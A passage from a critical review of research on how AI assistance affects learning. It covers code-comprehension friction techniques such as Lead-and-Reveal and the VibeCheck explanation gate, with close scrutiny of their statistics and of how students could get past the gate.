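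The researchers also asked the people who had AI in the second version how they had used it. The 61% who mostly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, the 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. The comparison group, which had no AI, solved 77%. Ignoring an assistant can hardly teach more than not having one, so the people who ignored it must have differed from the rest in motivation or arithmetic skill, even though the three easy questions at the start hadn't revealed it. The people who asked for hints may have differed too, which weakens the suggestion from their scores, similar to Shen and Tamkin's patterns, that using AI as a tutor helps.

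Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other help on the unaided problems. If some people in the comparison group used it anyway, as happened in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, their scores would be too high and the effect of AI would look worse than it is. But people in the AI group could also have cheated on the last three problems, so the direction of any error is uncertain.

In the paper, the researchers are pessimistic about tools that add questions or hints, which they call "band-aids" that might help at the margins but leave people tempted to hand work over. The experiments provide no evidence for this view, because the assistant they used always answered in full. Elsewhere, the researchers call it an open question whether an AI that guides people with questions would avoid the harm. They cite a trial in high-school mathematics in which a tutoring version of GPT-4 did less damage than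 the ordinary one.

### When practice with AI helped

Most researchers would now predict such losses. The first hypothesis in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) was that people would score lower unaided after practising with AI. Laypeople expect such losses too. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked a group of them how practising writing cover letters with an AI tool would affect learning, and the group predicted that it would impair it.

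They were wrong. People who had practised with the tool improved more on a later test without AI than people who had practised alone. Those who used the tool also put in less effort, as measured by time, keystrokes and their own ratings. In a second experiment, Lira and colleagues again found the advantage over practising alone, and they added a group that did not practise. This group only saw a letter written by the AI, which they could not edit, and did as well as the people who had worked with the tool. *Coach not crutch* (2025), another version of the paper, suggests that AI may teach by example.

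This experiment most likely turned out so differently because a cover letter shows the reader how to write another one. Its structure, tone and typical arguments are all visible, and someone who has read a good one can imitate them the next day. But learning from the AI that 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2 doesn't prepare someone for the next fraction problem, because the answer doesn't show the method. Code is somewhere in between, since it shows the solution but not why other solutions fail.

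The groups without AI also differed in the feedback they got. Programmers got error messages, and participants in the fraction experiments saw the correct solution whenever they answered wrongly. Someone who writes a weak cover letter gets no such feedback and may repeat the same mistakes. Practising alone therefore probably taught people less in the cover letter experiment than in the others, which made it easier for the AI group to do better.

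The difference in tests may matter as much as the difference in tasks. Lira and colleagues had people write another letter, whereas Shen and Tamkin gave a quiz that didn't require writing code. Their AI users might have done better if asked to write a second timer much like the first. Nobody asked the letter writers to explain what makes a letter good or to find the flaw in a bad one. The cover-letter result is therefore good evidence that people can pick up a style from AI output with little effort, but it doesn't show whether they can judge or repair a letter.

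A good example can teach more than unguided effort, at least to people who already know the basics, which counts against a simple reading of the older research on learning, in which effort is what teaches. Effort has the advantage when the AI's answer replaces the step that people need to practise. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found this pattern with logic puzzles. They let participants request help from an AI, varied the cost of each request, and found that people asked more often when it was lower. Once the AI was gone, those who had asked did worse than their aided results had suggested, and people who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. However, each participant decided whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more. The experiment shows that charging for help, a form of friction, reduces its use, but not that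 it improves learning.

Records from outside the laboratory suggest that the same tool can affect people differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a practice pattern that it associates with AI. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who also appeared on the rosters of two selective international competitions. The paper's explanation is that competitions that forbid AI select people who use it to add to their practice rather than to avoid practising. Strong programmers may also be better at learning from an AI's solutions, and observational data cannot separate the two explanations.

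## Seven ways to make a learner work through generated code, compared

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who chose to question the assistant about its code scored well on the quiz. Kazemitabaar and colleagues instead built seven techniques that require students to do some work on AI-written code before using it, and compared them with an assistant that only shows the code and explains it. Neither of their two studies found that students wrote significantly better code on their own after using one of the techniques. The team nevertheless calls Lead-and-Reveal the most effective of the seven.

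### What the student has to do

The team borrowed most of its ideas from programming lessons and revised the prototypes with five computing educators. To see how the techniques differ, suppose a student asks for a function that deletes pairs of identical neighbouring letters until none are left. It should turn "abbac" into "c", because deleting the two b's brings the two a's together, and they have to go as well. The AI writes this:

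```python
def collapse(text):
    kept = []
    for ch in text:
        if kept and kept[-1] == ch:
            kept.pop()
        else:
            kept.append(ch)
    return "".join(kept)
```

The list `kept` holds the letters kept so far, and `kept[-1]` is the last of them. If the next letter is the same, the function discards both. Otherwise it adds the new letter. The ordinary assistant, the baseline in both studies, gives the student this code with an explanation, and the student can use it immediately.

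Guided-Write-Over shows the code in grey, and the student has to type over it character by character. As they type, a note appears under each expression, and another beside the line explains what that line contributes to the solution. Typing errors turn yellow. After two wrong attempts at a character, the tool marks it red and moves on.

Solve-Code-Puzzle scrambles the lines and removes their indentation. The student drags each line into the correct position and indentation, so `kept.pop()` has to go under the `if` and be indented further. Teachers call such exercises Parsons problems and used them long before generative AI. A "check" button shows only whether the whole arrangement is correct, while a "hint" button marks the misplaced lines and which way each should move.

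In Verify-and-Review, the AI plants three or four errors in its own code, such as `kept.append(ch)` where `kept.pop()` belongs, and the student has to find and fix them. The student can run and edit the code, ask which lines still contain errors, and get increasingly specific hints, the last of which shows the corrected line.

Interactive-Pseudo-Code hides the code and shows an outline in plain language, such as "if the letter equals the last one kept, remove that one". The student writes the Python next to the outline. An AI checks the attempt and gives hints, and here too the last hint is the code itself.

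Explain-before-Usage shows the finished code, highlights part of it and asks a question, such as why the condition begins with `kept and`. (Without these words, the program would crash on the first letter, because an empty list has no last item.) The student types a short answer, and an AI scores it from 0 to 5 and gives feedback. Three to five such questions follow, depending on how complex the code is.

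This technique resembles an explanation gate, but the tool shows the correct answer after three failed attempts and lets the student continue. The other techniques also let students continue eventually, after hints or a set number of attempts. A patient student can get through most of them without understanding much, so the two studies tested the effect of requiring extra effort more than the effect of requiring proof of understanding.

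### Lead-and-Reveal, step by step

Lead-and-Reveal hides the finished code and asks the student what the next step has to do. In the first version, the student picked an answer from a list. If the question was what `collapse` should create first, the choices might be a counter, an empty list and a sorted copy of the text. In the second version, the student gets some context before each question and answers in their own words. For `collapse`, the questions and acceptable answers might be as follows.

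| Question | Acceptable answer | Code that appears |
|---|---|---|
| A deletion can bring two earlier letters together. What does the function have to remember? | The letters it has kept so far | `kept = []` |
| How should it go through the text? | One letter at a time, from the left | `for ch in text:` |
| What should it check about each letter? | Whether it equals the last letter kept, if there is one | `if kept and kept[-1] == ch:` |
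| What should happen if the two are equal? | Drop the kept letter and don't add the new one | `kept.pop()` |
| What should happen otherwise? | Add the new letter to the list | `else:` and `kept.append(ch)` |
| What remains to be done at the end? | Join the kept letters and return them | `return "".join(kept)` |

A student might answer the third question with "whether it equals the letter before it in the text". An AI reads the answer and could reply with a hint, such as asking what the last a in "abba" is next to once both b's are gone. The student then tries again. When the line appears, it comes with an explanation of how it fits into the solution. Someone who answers all six questions has described the whole method in words, though the AI chose the questions and their order.

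### Trace-and-Predict, step by step

In Trace-and-Predict, the student moves forwards or backwards through a run of the visible code while the tool displays the current value of each variable. With the input "abbac", the run looks like this:

| Letter read | `kept` before | What happens | `kept` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | empty | The letter is new | a |
| b | a | The letters differ | a, b |
| b | a, b | The letters match | a |
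| a | a | The letters match | empty |
| c | empty | The letter is new | c |

At the harder points, the tool stops and hides what comes next. In the first version, it might stop at the second b and have the student predict what `kept` will hold after the next line. A student who thinks the code adds every letter to the list would answer "a, b, b", learn this is wrong, and try again. After the third attempt, the tool gives the answer.

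Students found these questions about single lines too easy, so the second version asks about larger blocks. For example, it could stop before the loop and ask what `kept` will hold when the loop finishes (the answer is "c"). The team also added questions from Explain-before-Usage, so the student next has to say what the highlighted block is for. A good answer is that it cancels pairs of identical neighbouring letters, ignoring any letters already cancelled.

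A learner can predict every value correctly by following the rules of Python, without seeing why a list solves the problem. With Lead-and-Reveal, learners give the reasoning first, which is closer to what people do when they write a program. But a trace shows what the code really does, including on inputs its writer had not thought about.

### The first study

For the first study, Kazemitabaar and colleagues recruited 82 students, with an average age of 19, from one university course on data structures. More than half already used AI tools for programming at least weekly. The researchers gave everyone a short code-reading test, used the scores to form eight evenly matched groups of ten or eleven, and randomly assigned the techniques to the groups.

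The students then used their technique on a warm-up and four tasks. Two tasks used stacks, as `collapse` does, where the last item added is removed first, and two used queues, where the first item added is removed first. The researchers and the course instructor chose tasks a little too hard for the students to solve alone. Afterwards the students filled in a questionnaire and wrote two programs without AI, each with nearly the same structure as one of the practice tasks. A student who had practised on `collapse`, for example, might have to write a function that deletes the previous letter whenever it reaches a "#".

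The baseline group averaged 31.5 points and the Lead-and-Reveal group 58.3. Solve-Code-Puzzle and Trace-and-Predict both averaged 54.1. These gaps are large, but scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 28 in the baseline group and 38 to 40 in the other three. After adjustment for the earlier test, the comparison between Lead-and-Reveal and the baseline had a p-value of .058, which is above both the usual threshold of .05 and the researchers' stricter one of .007. The p-values for Solve-Code-Puzzle and Trace-and-Predict were .108 and .123.

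The true advantage of Lead-and-Reveal could be anything from zero to about 54 points, by a standard calculation from these figures. Its result also probably looks better than it is, because it is the highest of seven noisy averages. If all seven techniques had been equally good, luck alone would have put the top group about 16 points above their common average.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small and estimate that 153 people would have been enough. That number seems to be for testing whether the eight groups differ at all. A study would need roughly 50 people per group, or about 400 in total, to show that Lead-and-Reveal in particular beats the baseline at the .007 threshold, assuming the effect is as large as the one observed.

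The groups spent different amounts of time in training, which makes their scores harder to interpret. Baseline students took about 10 minutes on average, Lead-and-Reveal students about 15, and students who typed over the code or solved puzzles more than 17. No group studied the plain code for 15 minutes, so if Lead-and-Reveal does help, the extra time may be part of the reason. The baseline students also had reason to read carefully, because the researchers had advised everyone to move on only when confident that they understood the code. The techniques might have done better in a comparison with students who paste code without reading it.

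The questionnaire included the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate the demands of a task on six scales, including frustration. Average frustration was 72.7 for Verify-and-Review and 46.7 for the baseline. The researchers call this difference significant, but its p-value of .035 doesn't meet their own threshold. The evidence is slightly better for physical demand, which students rated at 60.0 when they wrote code from an outline and 65.7 when they typed over generated code, against 36.4 for the baseline. The first of these differences meets the threshold (p = .005).

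The students' comments help explain the ratings. One student called typing over the code "extremely annoying". Six of the eleven who had to find planted errors said the errors confused them, and another said the hints ended up as plain corrections, which left nothing to think about. Students who answered questions about code they could see liked having to think harder, though one complained of learning only "little bits of it".

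The test asked students only to write code, which may have been unfair to some of the techniques. Verify-and-Review gives practice in finding faults, but nobody tested whether its users got better at it. Trace-and-Predict trains people to work out what existing code does, so its users might have done better on a comprehension quiz. Lead-and-Reveal gives practice in planning code before writing it, so it had an advantage on this test.

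Once they had the code, students in the baseline group ran it 3.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times in the Trace-and-Predict group and 0.3 times in the outline group. The researchers suggest that students had already run or checked the code during the exercise. That is plausible, but it also means that a compulsory exercise can replace testing that students would otherwise have done on their own, which would matter if the code were wrong.

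### The second study

The researchers tested Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict in a second study. They dropped the puzzle because it took longer and some students found it exhausting, although its average equalled Trace-and-Predict's. The puzzle may have deserved another test, because in *Personalized Parsons Puzzles as Scaffolding Enhance Practice Engagement* (2025), students who asked for help spent longer on a puzzle than on a complete AI solution.

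This time, 42 students from a later semester of the course used both revised techniques and the baseline, each for a different topic (stacks, queues and double-ended queues). Because every student tried all three, differences in ability affected the comparison less than before. The researchers varied which technique went with which topic. After a 15-minute break, the students completed two programs per topic without AI, filling in three to five missing lines in each.

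| | Baseline | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided score | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Average time with the technique | 7 min 51 s | 14 min 17 s | 20 min 51 s |
| Task load | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Accuracy on the technique's questions | – | 58% | 76% |

The scores did not differ significantly (p = .150). Lead-and-Reveal, which scored highest in the first study, had the lowest average. A cautious calculation from the reported figures puts its true effect on this test between 20 points below the baseline and 15 points above it, which excludes an advantage as large as the earlier 27 points.

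The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. In the second, students practised less with each technique, the baseline now included explanations that appeared when the student pointed at a line, and filling gaps is easier than starting from an empty editor. Students who had just spent 15 minutes explaining each step may also have read the next plain code more carefully, which would raise the baseline's score. Still, the simplest explanation for most of the drop is that luck had inflated the first result.

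The extra time is much more certain than any benefit. Lead-and-Reveal took 1.82 times as long as the baseline, and Trace-and-Predict took 2.66 times as long. The test of these times covers only 30 of the 42 students, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues don't explain why, but the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). Students also found Trace-and-Predict more demanding, especially in time pressure, and 15 said they would be reluctant to use it. They found Lead-and-Reveal no more demanding than the baseline, even though it took longer and its questions were harder for them. This is a good result for Lead-and-Reveal, because students will stop using a tool they find tedious, even if it teaches them well.

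Trace-and-Predict had a higher average than Lead-and-Reveal, although the generation effect would favour Lead-and-Reveal because, unlike Trace-and-Predict, it makes users commit to an answer before they see the code. The difference may be due to chance, and Trace-and-Predict users also spent almost 50% longer on the task. Lead-and-Reveal users may also have got too few answers right to benefit. Their accuracy was only 58%, with full credit for a correct first attempt and half credit for a correct second.

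### Did Lead-and-Reveal improve calibration?

The main claim for Lead-and-Reveal in the second study is about calibration. Students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each topic's main task, and the researchers compared these ratings with the later scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if ranking students by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by score, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

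The correlation between what students thought they could do and what they could actually do was .26 for Lead-and-Reveal (p = .017), .16 for the baseline (p = .136) and .15 for Trace-and-Predict (p = .171). Kazemitabaar and colleagues conclude that Lead-and-Reveal significantly improved this match.

These three tests only show whether each correlation differs from zero. One correlation can be significant and another not, even when the two barely differ. The claim requires a test of whether .26 differs from .16, and the researchers report none. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

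The researchers also seem to have counted every student twice when calculating the p-values. With 42 people, a correlation of .26 has a p-value of about .10. The reported value is .017, which matches 84 data points, as do the other two p-values. Each student completed two test programs per technique, so the researchers seem to have paired the same confidence rating with both scores. Those scores aren't independent, because someone good at the first stack problem will probably be good at the second.

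How much this matters depends on how closely related the two scores were. The correct value is probably between the reported .017, which would be about right if the scores were unrelated, and about .10, which would be right if they were identical. The researchers' threshold for three comparisons was .0167 (.05 divided by three), so the reported value is already borderline, and any correction would push it above the threshold.

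The correlation is also modest. At .26, students' confidence accounts for about 7% of the variation in their ranks, compared with under 3% for the baseline. The figure in Balepur and colleagues' experiment was about a third, though their quiz concerned code that students had just submitted. To find out whether students were also overconfident, Kazemitabaar and colleagues would have had to ask them to predict their scores, such as how many of the missing lines they expected to get right.

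Lead-and-Reveal could plausibly improve calibration, because a student who gets several questions wrong learns something about the limits of their knowledge that they wouldn't learn from reading a finished solution. The data are compatible with this effect but provide little evidence for it.

Lead-and-Reveal was the most tolerable of the demanding techniques, but there is no reliable evidence so far that it affects learning. It had a non-significant lead in a small study, came last in a better one, and produced a calibration result that probably doesn't meet the researchers' own standard. In the abstract, Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that their results "highlight the most effective technique" and describe Lead-and-Reveal, so a reader would assume that its users learned more.

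Other papers already cite the stronger version of the finding. For example, *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (2025), which is about spreadsheet code, cites the comparison as favouring Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict.

### When the AI is wrong or the student has another idea

The students in both studies received code that the researchers had generated in advance, and everyone assumed it was correct. A real assistant makes mistakes. For example, it might write `collapse` to compare each letter with the previous letter in the original text instead of the last letter kept. On "abba", this version removes the b's but leaves "aa".

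A student using Trace-and-Predict could notice the fault, because the run ends with two a's that the code should have removed. The choice of sample matters, since the faulty code gives the right result for "aab". Lead-and-Reveal could make things worse. Its questions come from the generated code, so a student who correctly answers that each letter has to match the last one kept might be told to try again. That could persuade the student to accept the faulty logic before the line appears.

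Kazemitabaar and colleagues recognise that a technique that hides the code depends more on the code being right. They propose that the tool should run test cases first and question the student only if the code passes. This would catch many errors, including the one above if "abba" is among the tests, but not those the tests miss. Errors are also rarer with newer models than with GPT-4, which the studies used and which is several generations old. The code still needs checking, but neither study measured whether any technique helps people find a fault that the AI made unintentionally. The paper's conclusion that Lead-and-Reveal has the potential to prevent over-reliance therefore goes beyond its data.

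Correct code can also cause trouble if the student had a different solution in mind. For `collapse`, many people would search the text for a double letter, delete it, and start again until none are left. This works, but it is slow on long texts. A student with this plan doesn't need a list of kept letters, so they have no good answer to Lead-and-Reveal's question about what the function has to remember.

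This happened to some of the students. One student in the first study felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing", and in the second study ten of the 42 complained that Lead-and-Reveal was too inflexible. Students who typed over the code or solved puzzles made similar complaints, for example that the puzzle accepted only one order of lines when another would have worked equally well.

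It also affects how to interpret the 58% accuracy. Kazemitabaar and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that Lead-and-Reveal challenged students more, and usefully, because the questions were about solving the problem. But some of the wrong answers may have been sensible steps towards another solution, in which case the figure partly measures how well students guessed the AI's plan. Hints won't fix this, since they lead back to the same plan. A better tool would ask for the student's approach first, then generate code that follows it or show where it fails. The students in these studies couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions.

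### Friction-induced AI and later work

Kazemitabaar and colleagues generalize from the two studies to an idea they call "Friction-Induced AI". Such a system involves people in producing a solution and challenges them along the way before letting them use it. They think good friction concerns the real decisions in a problem, and they advise against making people retype code, translate an outline line by line, trace variables one by one, or search for errors mixed into correct code.

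The advice against retyping is better supported than the advice against tracing or planted errors. Retyping took a long time and annoyed people, and nothing suggests that it helped them. Users also disliked how long Trace-and-Predict took, but it had the highest average in the second study. The evidence against planted errors comes from one group of eleven students, whose editor also lacked ordinary debugging features.

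The researchers expect the idea to also work outside education. An AI that repairs a program could take the user through the diagnosis, and one that makes design decisions could ask the user to weigh the alternatives. They argue that this would help people catch errors immediately and prevent a loss of productivity in the long run, and they mention their own data-analysis tool, in which users can step in and correct the AI's work. Neither benefit follows from the two studies. The students took their tests on the same day they practiced, so the results don't show how much they retained after a week.

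No direct replication of either study seems to have appeared by October 2026, but the designs have been influential. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) drew on Guided-Write-Over, Explain-before-Usage, Trace-and-Predict and many other designs to develop three kinds of friction for general chatbots. Sankaranarayanan tested a stricter version of the explanation requirement in a randomised experiment. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) returns to timing with a design called "Engage-to-Unlock", and cites an experiment in which writers who thought of ideas before getting AI help had more original ideas than writers who had the AI from the start.

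A simpler kind of friction is to make copying awkward. In a small pilot, *Do Not Copy/Paste* (2026) used special text characters to make it harder for students to copy AI code directly into their own programs. Students who met this barrier reported editing the code more and copying it less. They also rated their understanding and learning higher, averaging 4.00 against 2.83 on the first task and 5.00 against 3.50 on the second, and reported little frustration. One said the barrier forced them to read the code before running it. These results are self-reported, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues distrust people's own sense of having understood. The barrier group also needed more attempts to submit a working program, which could mean careful revision or more mistakes.

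People's tolerance for friction varies too. *Drag or Traction* (2026) gave designers AI output that was deliberately unfinished, so they had to work on it. Some called this "liberating" and compared it to a game, while others felt it only slowed them down. Kazemitabaar and colleagues propose letting users choose the kind of friction they prefer, which might reduce complaints. But if users can also choose no friction, the people who most need to slow down may well choose that.

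## Blocking generated code until the user can explain it

Most of the techniques that Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested eventually let students continue whether or not they understood the code. Sankaranarayanan's VibeCheck, a plugin for the code editor Cursor, is stricter. Its "explanation gate" holds the code back until a second AI model accepts the student's explanation. In an experiment with 78 beginners, students who faced the gate were much more likely to repair a fault in their own program afterwards than students who used the same AI freely. But the gate's question was about the same part of the program as the fault, so the experiment can't show whether the gate would help with other faults.

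### How the gate works

Suppose a student is building a web page for choosing courses and asks the AI for the function that enrols someone. The AI might write this:

```js
async function enrollCourse(course) {
  setCourses([...courses, course]);
  const reply = await fetch("/enroll?id=" + course.id);
  if (!reply.ok) setCourses(courses);
}
```

The function first adds the course to the list on the screen. It then sends a request to the database and uses `await` to wait for the reply. If the database rejects the request, the function restores the old list. Programmers call this a rollback, and they call the data that the page displays, such as this list, its state.

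With VibeCheck, the student gets this code into the program as follows:

1. The student clicks "Apply", which normally merges the code into the open file. The plugin intercepts the click and holds the code back.
2. A window covers the editor and tells the student to explain the code's "causal logic" and how it handles state updates.
3. The plugin sends the answer to GPT-4o, which grades it from 1 to 5. To get a 3, the lowest passing grade, the student has to explain how the parts of the code work together. A 5 is for an answer that covers unusual cases or the design of the whole program.
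4. Below 3, the student sees a guiding question and has to try again. Otherwise the plugin merges the code.

"It signs the student up and updates the page" would fail because anyone could infer that from the function's name. The guiding question might be what the student would see if the database rejected the request. A passing answer could be: "The course appears immediately, but the function waits for the database's response. If the request is rejected, the function restores the old list so the page doesn't keep showing a course the student didn't get." This explains why the function has to wait and how the response affects the list.

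### The experiment

Sankaranarayanan recruited 53 undergraduates in computing and related subjects and 25 recent graduates of coding bootcamps, with an average age of 22. They could write loops and functions in JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups, which worked without AI, with unrestricted use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or with the same model behind the gate.

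Participants had up to 90 minutes to build the course page, which also had to warn about overlapping classes. The experimenter then removed the `await` keywords and the rollback from their enrolment code and tested whether they could repair it in 30 minutes without AI.

| | No AI | Free AI | Gated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the program on 12 checks | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
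| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

Building took about a third longer with the gate, a smaller increase than with Lead-and-Reveal or Trace-and-Predict. The gated students still finished well before the students without AI. The gated students' programs scored about three points lower than the free-AI group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .64).

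The gap in repair rates between the two AI groups is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 63. At the lower end, the gate would help about one student in seven make the repair, and at the upper end nearly two in three. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p is between .005 and .01, depending on the test), so the groups very probably differ, but 38 points is not a reliable estimate of how much.

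The paper also contains a small statistical error. It reports a chi-square of 13.8 for the comparison of all three groups, but the reported counts give about 12.7. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if repairs were equally common in every group. The correction raises the p-value from .001 to just under .002, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Sankaranarayanan also concludes that the gate can "restore" comprehension, meaning that gated students end up about as capable as people who worked without AI. The data are too weak to support this, because the gated group's repair rate was eight points lower than that of the group without AI, with an interval from 33 points lower to 18 points higher.

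The results for the group without AI are also hard to interpret. The paper states that everyone in the two AI groups had working enrolment code before the experimenter damaged it, but it doesn't state this for the group without AI. According to one of its tables, that group had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, which is hard to reconcile with their average score of 65%. Some of them may have had no enrolment function to repair, or a much simpler one.

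### The question matched the fault

Each time the window appeared, its question was about state updates, and the fault was in how the program updated its state. The paper's sample answers for the levels of its grading scale overlap with the fault even more closely. The lowest passing answer explains that `await` makes the program wait for the database before it changes the list of courses, and the best answer mentions a rollback. The experimenter removed both the `await` and the rollback.

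The gated students each made about 16 attempts at explaining state updates. When a course then vanished from the page, they had a good idea where to look, while the free-AI group had been given no such hint. Of the gated students who repaired the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan takes this as support for the gate, but students would say the same if the gate had only pointed them to the fault.

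Asking about state updates is reasonable, because they are central to React and a common source of faults. A gate that only prepared students for the most likely faults would still be useful. But the paper makes the broader claim that students who used the gate understood the structure of their program. The experimenter could have tested this by planting a fault in the search box or in the check for overlapping classes.

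Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, avoided this problem by using standard kinds of faults, such as a number that is off by one or a reversed condition. Their 35 participants, a mixture of students, academic staff and professional developers, wrote one small Java program themselves and produced another with an AI chat. The experimenter then planted faults in both programs, and participants had to find them. They found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves, and took 20% less time.

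That experiment had no gate and used much smaller tasks. Still, the disadvantage of AI-written code was modest, whereas in the VibeCheck experiment the free-AI group's repair rate was 46 points lower than that of people without AI. The measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but a single fault that depends on one idea can easily produce a larger gap than several ordinary faults. Participants who hadn't thought about waiting for the database had little chance of repairing the VibeCheck fault, however well they knew the rest of their program.

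The extra time could also explain part of the result. Gated students spent 16 minutes longer on the program than the free-AI group, and the typical student spent about 14 minutes at the gate. The experiment had no comparison group that had to spend the same time on the code without explaining it. If another group's "Apply" button had stayed locked for two minutes per insertion, some of its members would probably have read the code out of boredom.

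The repair test also came straight after the building phase. A pointer to the right function helps most while students still remember it, so the advantage could shrink within days. But the older experiments on recall found that its benefits grow with delay. Sankaranarayanan leaves the effect of delay to future work and has published the plugin, the task and the automated checks, so another team could repeat the experiment with a different fault and a later test.

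### Measuring "epistemic debt"

Sankaranarayanan describes the free-AI group's lack of understanding as epistemic debt. Other researchers use similar terms with slightly different meanings. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) applies the idea to organisations and defines the debt as the gap between what a system does and what its maintainers can explain. The debt's "principal" is the share of the system's behaviour that no maintainer understands.

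Oertel and colleagues define individual cognitive debt as insufficient comprehension for a particular task. This is the easiest definition to test, because it doesn't assume one right amount of understanding. A student may understand the enrolment function well enough to reword an error message but not to repair the function.

The VibeCheck paper also calculates a group's epistemic debt as its average program score minus the percentage of its members who repaired the fault. This gives 69.3 for the free-AI group (92.4 − 23.1) and 27.6 for the gated group (89.1 − 61.5), so the paper reports that the gate reduced epistemic debt by 41.7 points.

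This subtraction has no clear meaning, because the first figure is the share of checks that an average program passed and the second is the share of people who managed one particular repair. An easier fault would lower the "debt" even if nobody had learned anything. About three of the 41.7 points come from the gated students' slightly worse programs, so a worse program counts as reducing debt. By the same formula, the group without AI had a debt of −4. The repair counts are more informative on their own.

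### Getting past the gate without understanding

The 26 gated students made 412 attempts at 172 gates, an average of 2.4 per gate, and the most common number was two. If every gate ended with a pass, the judge rejected 240 answers. According to the paper, 62% of the rejected answers were tautological: they repeated the student's request or the names in the code without explaining any cause.

Students usually passed after some feedback, which is encouraging if the guiding question made them go back to the code. They may also have learned what kind of sentence the judge accepts, and the feedback can help with that by supplying technical terms. One example in the paper is a question about how the "dependency array" affects the update loop, and a student could use that term in the next answer without knowing what it means.

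At least one student seems to have passed this way. The paper describes a participant who had to explain generated code before using it and gave mostly tautological explanations, which researchers who study tutoring software call "gaming the system". The student built a program that scored 82% but then ran out of time on the repair.

Students could also have got their explanations from an AI. They had Claude open next to their code, so they could ask it how the code handles state updates and retype the reply. Such answers would probably score well. *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (2023), which drew on a course of about 1,000 students, found that a model's explanations got higher ratings for accuracy and clarity than the students' own. Sankaranarayanan had GPT-4o grade the answers because the code came from Claude and models tend to favour their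 own writing. This bias matters only if students submit AI-written explanations, and it could help a student who gets one from ChatGPT.

Another way around the gates is to ask for larger pieces of code. If the AI writes the whole program at once, the student has to explain it only once, and presumably in less detail. Most participants don't seem to have done this, since they met an average of 6.6 gates in a task with about six main parts. People who use such a tool every day would have more reason to try. Some might also copy code out of the chat by hand, because the paper describes controls on pasting only for the group without AI.

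Annoyance makes such tricks more likely. In the survey afterwards, 72% of the gated students said they had at first found the gate annoying or an obstacle. (72% of 26 people and 64% of the 16 who made the repair are not whole numbers, so some of them probably skipped these questions.) The students had been paid to stay for two hours, whereas a programmer at work can uninstall a plugin that annoys them.

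### How reliably a model can grade explanations

The gate depends on GPT-4o telling good explanations from bad ones, but the paper reports no comparison between its grades and a teacher's. Sankaranarayanan set the model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary, to 0.1 to make the grades consistent, but consistent grades can still be wrong. The grading instructions printed in the paper include the scale but not the code being explained. The plugin may send the code separately, but if it doesn't, GPT-4o can only assess whether an explanation sounds right.

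Programming teachers have worked on a similar problem for years, because many of them ask students to explain code in plain English, and the answers are hard to grade consistently. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) describes an older program that learned from human-graded answers and graded about as well as human teaching assistants. But the program needed a new set of graded answers for every question, so it wouldn't work for a gate, where the code is different each time. It also couldn't tell students what their answers lacked.

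*Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) describes a way to check an explanation by running code. A model writes a function from the student's explanation, and the explanation counts as correct if that function passes the tests for the original one. On answers from past exams, this method agreed only moderately with human graders, mainly because it was too lenient towards students who described the code line by line. For the enrolment function, such a student might write that it adds the course to the list, sends a request, waits, and resets the list if the reply isn't OK. A model could rebuild the function from that description even if the student didn't know why the function has to wait.

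The VibeCheck judge evaluates explanations directly, so it may be better or worse at distinguishing understanding from paraphrase. But it also has to make this distinction, because a gate that accepts paraphrases mainly tests whether students can restate code in English.

Follow-up questions might help, since a student who has copied a good explanation will often struggle to defend it. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI examiner questioned students in a real course about programs they had submitted, and the result counted towards their grade. Scores from the 16-minute conversation were unrelated to the quality of the submitted code but correlated with students' performance across their degree. The examiner apparently measured something the programs didn't reveal, which could be understanding of the code or a more general ability to talk about programming. The researchers have not yet compared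 its scores with those of human examiners.

If the judge is too lenient, the gate only wastes time. If the judge is too strict, a student with a correct but unusual explanation can be stuck indefinitely, because VibeCheck does not release the code after a set number of failed attempts. Accurate grading matters less for a gate than for an exam, since a gate may work reasonably well with a mediocre judge as long as students believe they have to understand the code to get through.

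### Does asking the AI for an explanation help?

The six people in the free-AI group who repaired the fault had often asked Claude about its code, for example why it had used a certain React function. Sankaranarayanan describes this as treating the AI as a consultant and argues that the gate forces everyone to do it. Two other experiments recorded whether people asked for explanations, with conflicting results.

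| Experiment | People | What went with asking for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sankaranarayanan, free-AI group | 26 | The six who repaired the fault had sent 4.2 explanatory prompts on average, and the 20 who failed 0.4 |
| Shen and Tamkin, AI group | 24 | Quiz scores of 65–86% in the three patterns built around explanations or concepts, and 24–39% in the other three |
| Balepur and colleagues, agent group | 27 | The six who asked had the lowest comprehension, 63.5%, compared with 65–74% for users of the other kinds of prompt |

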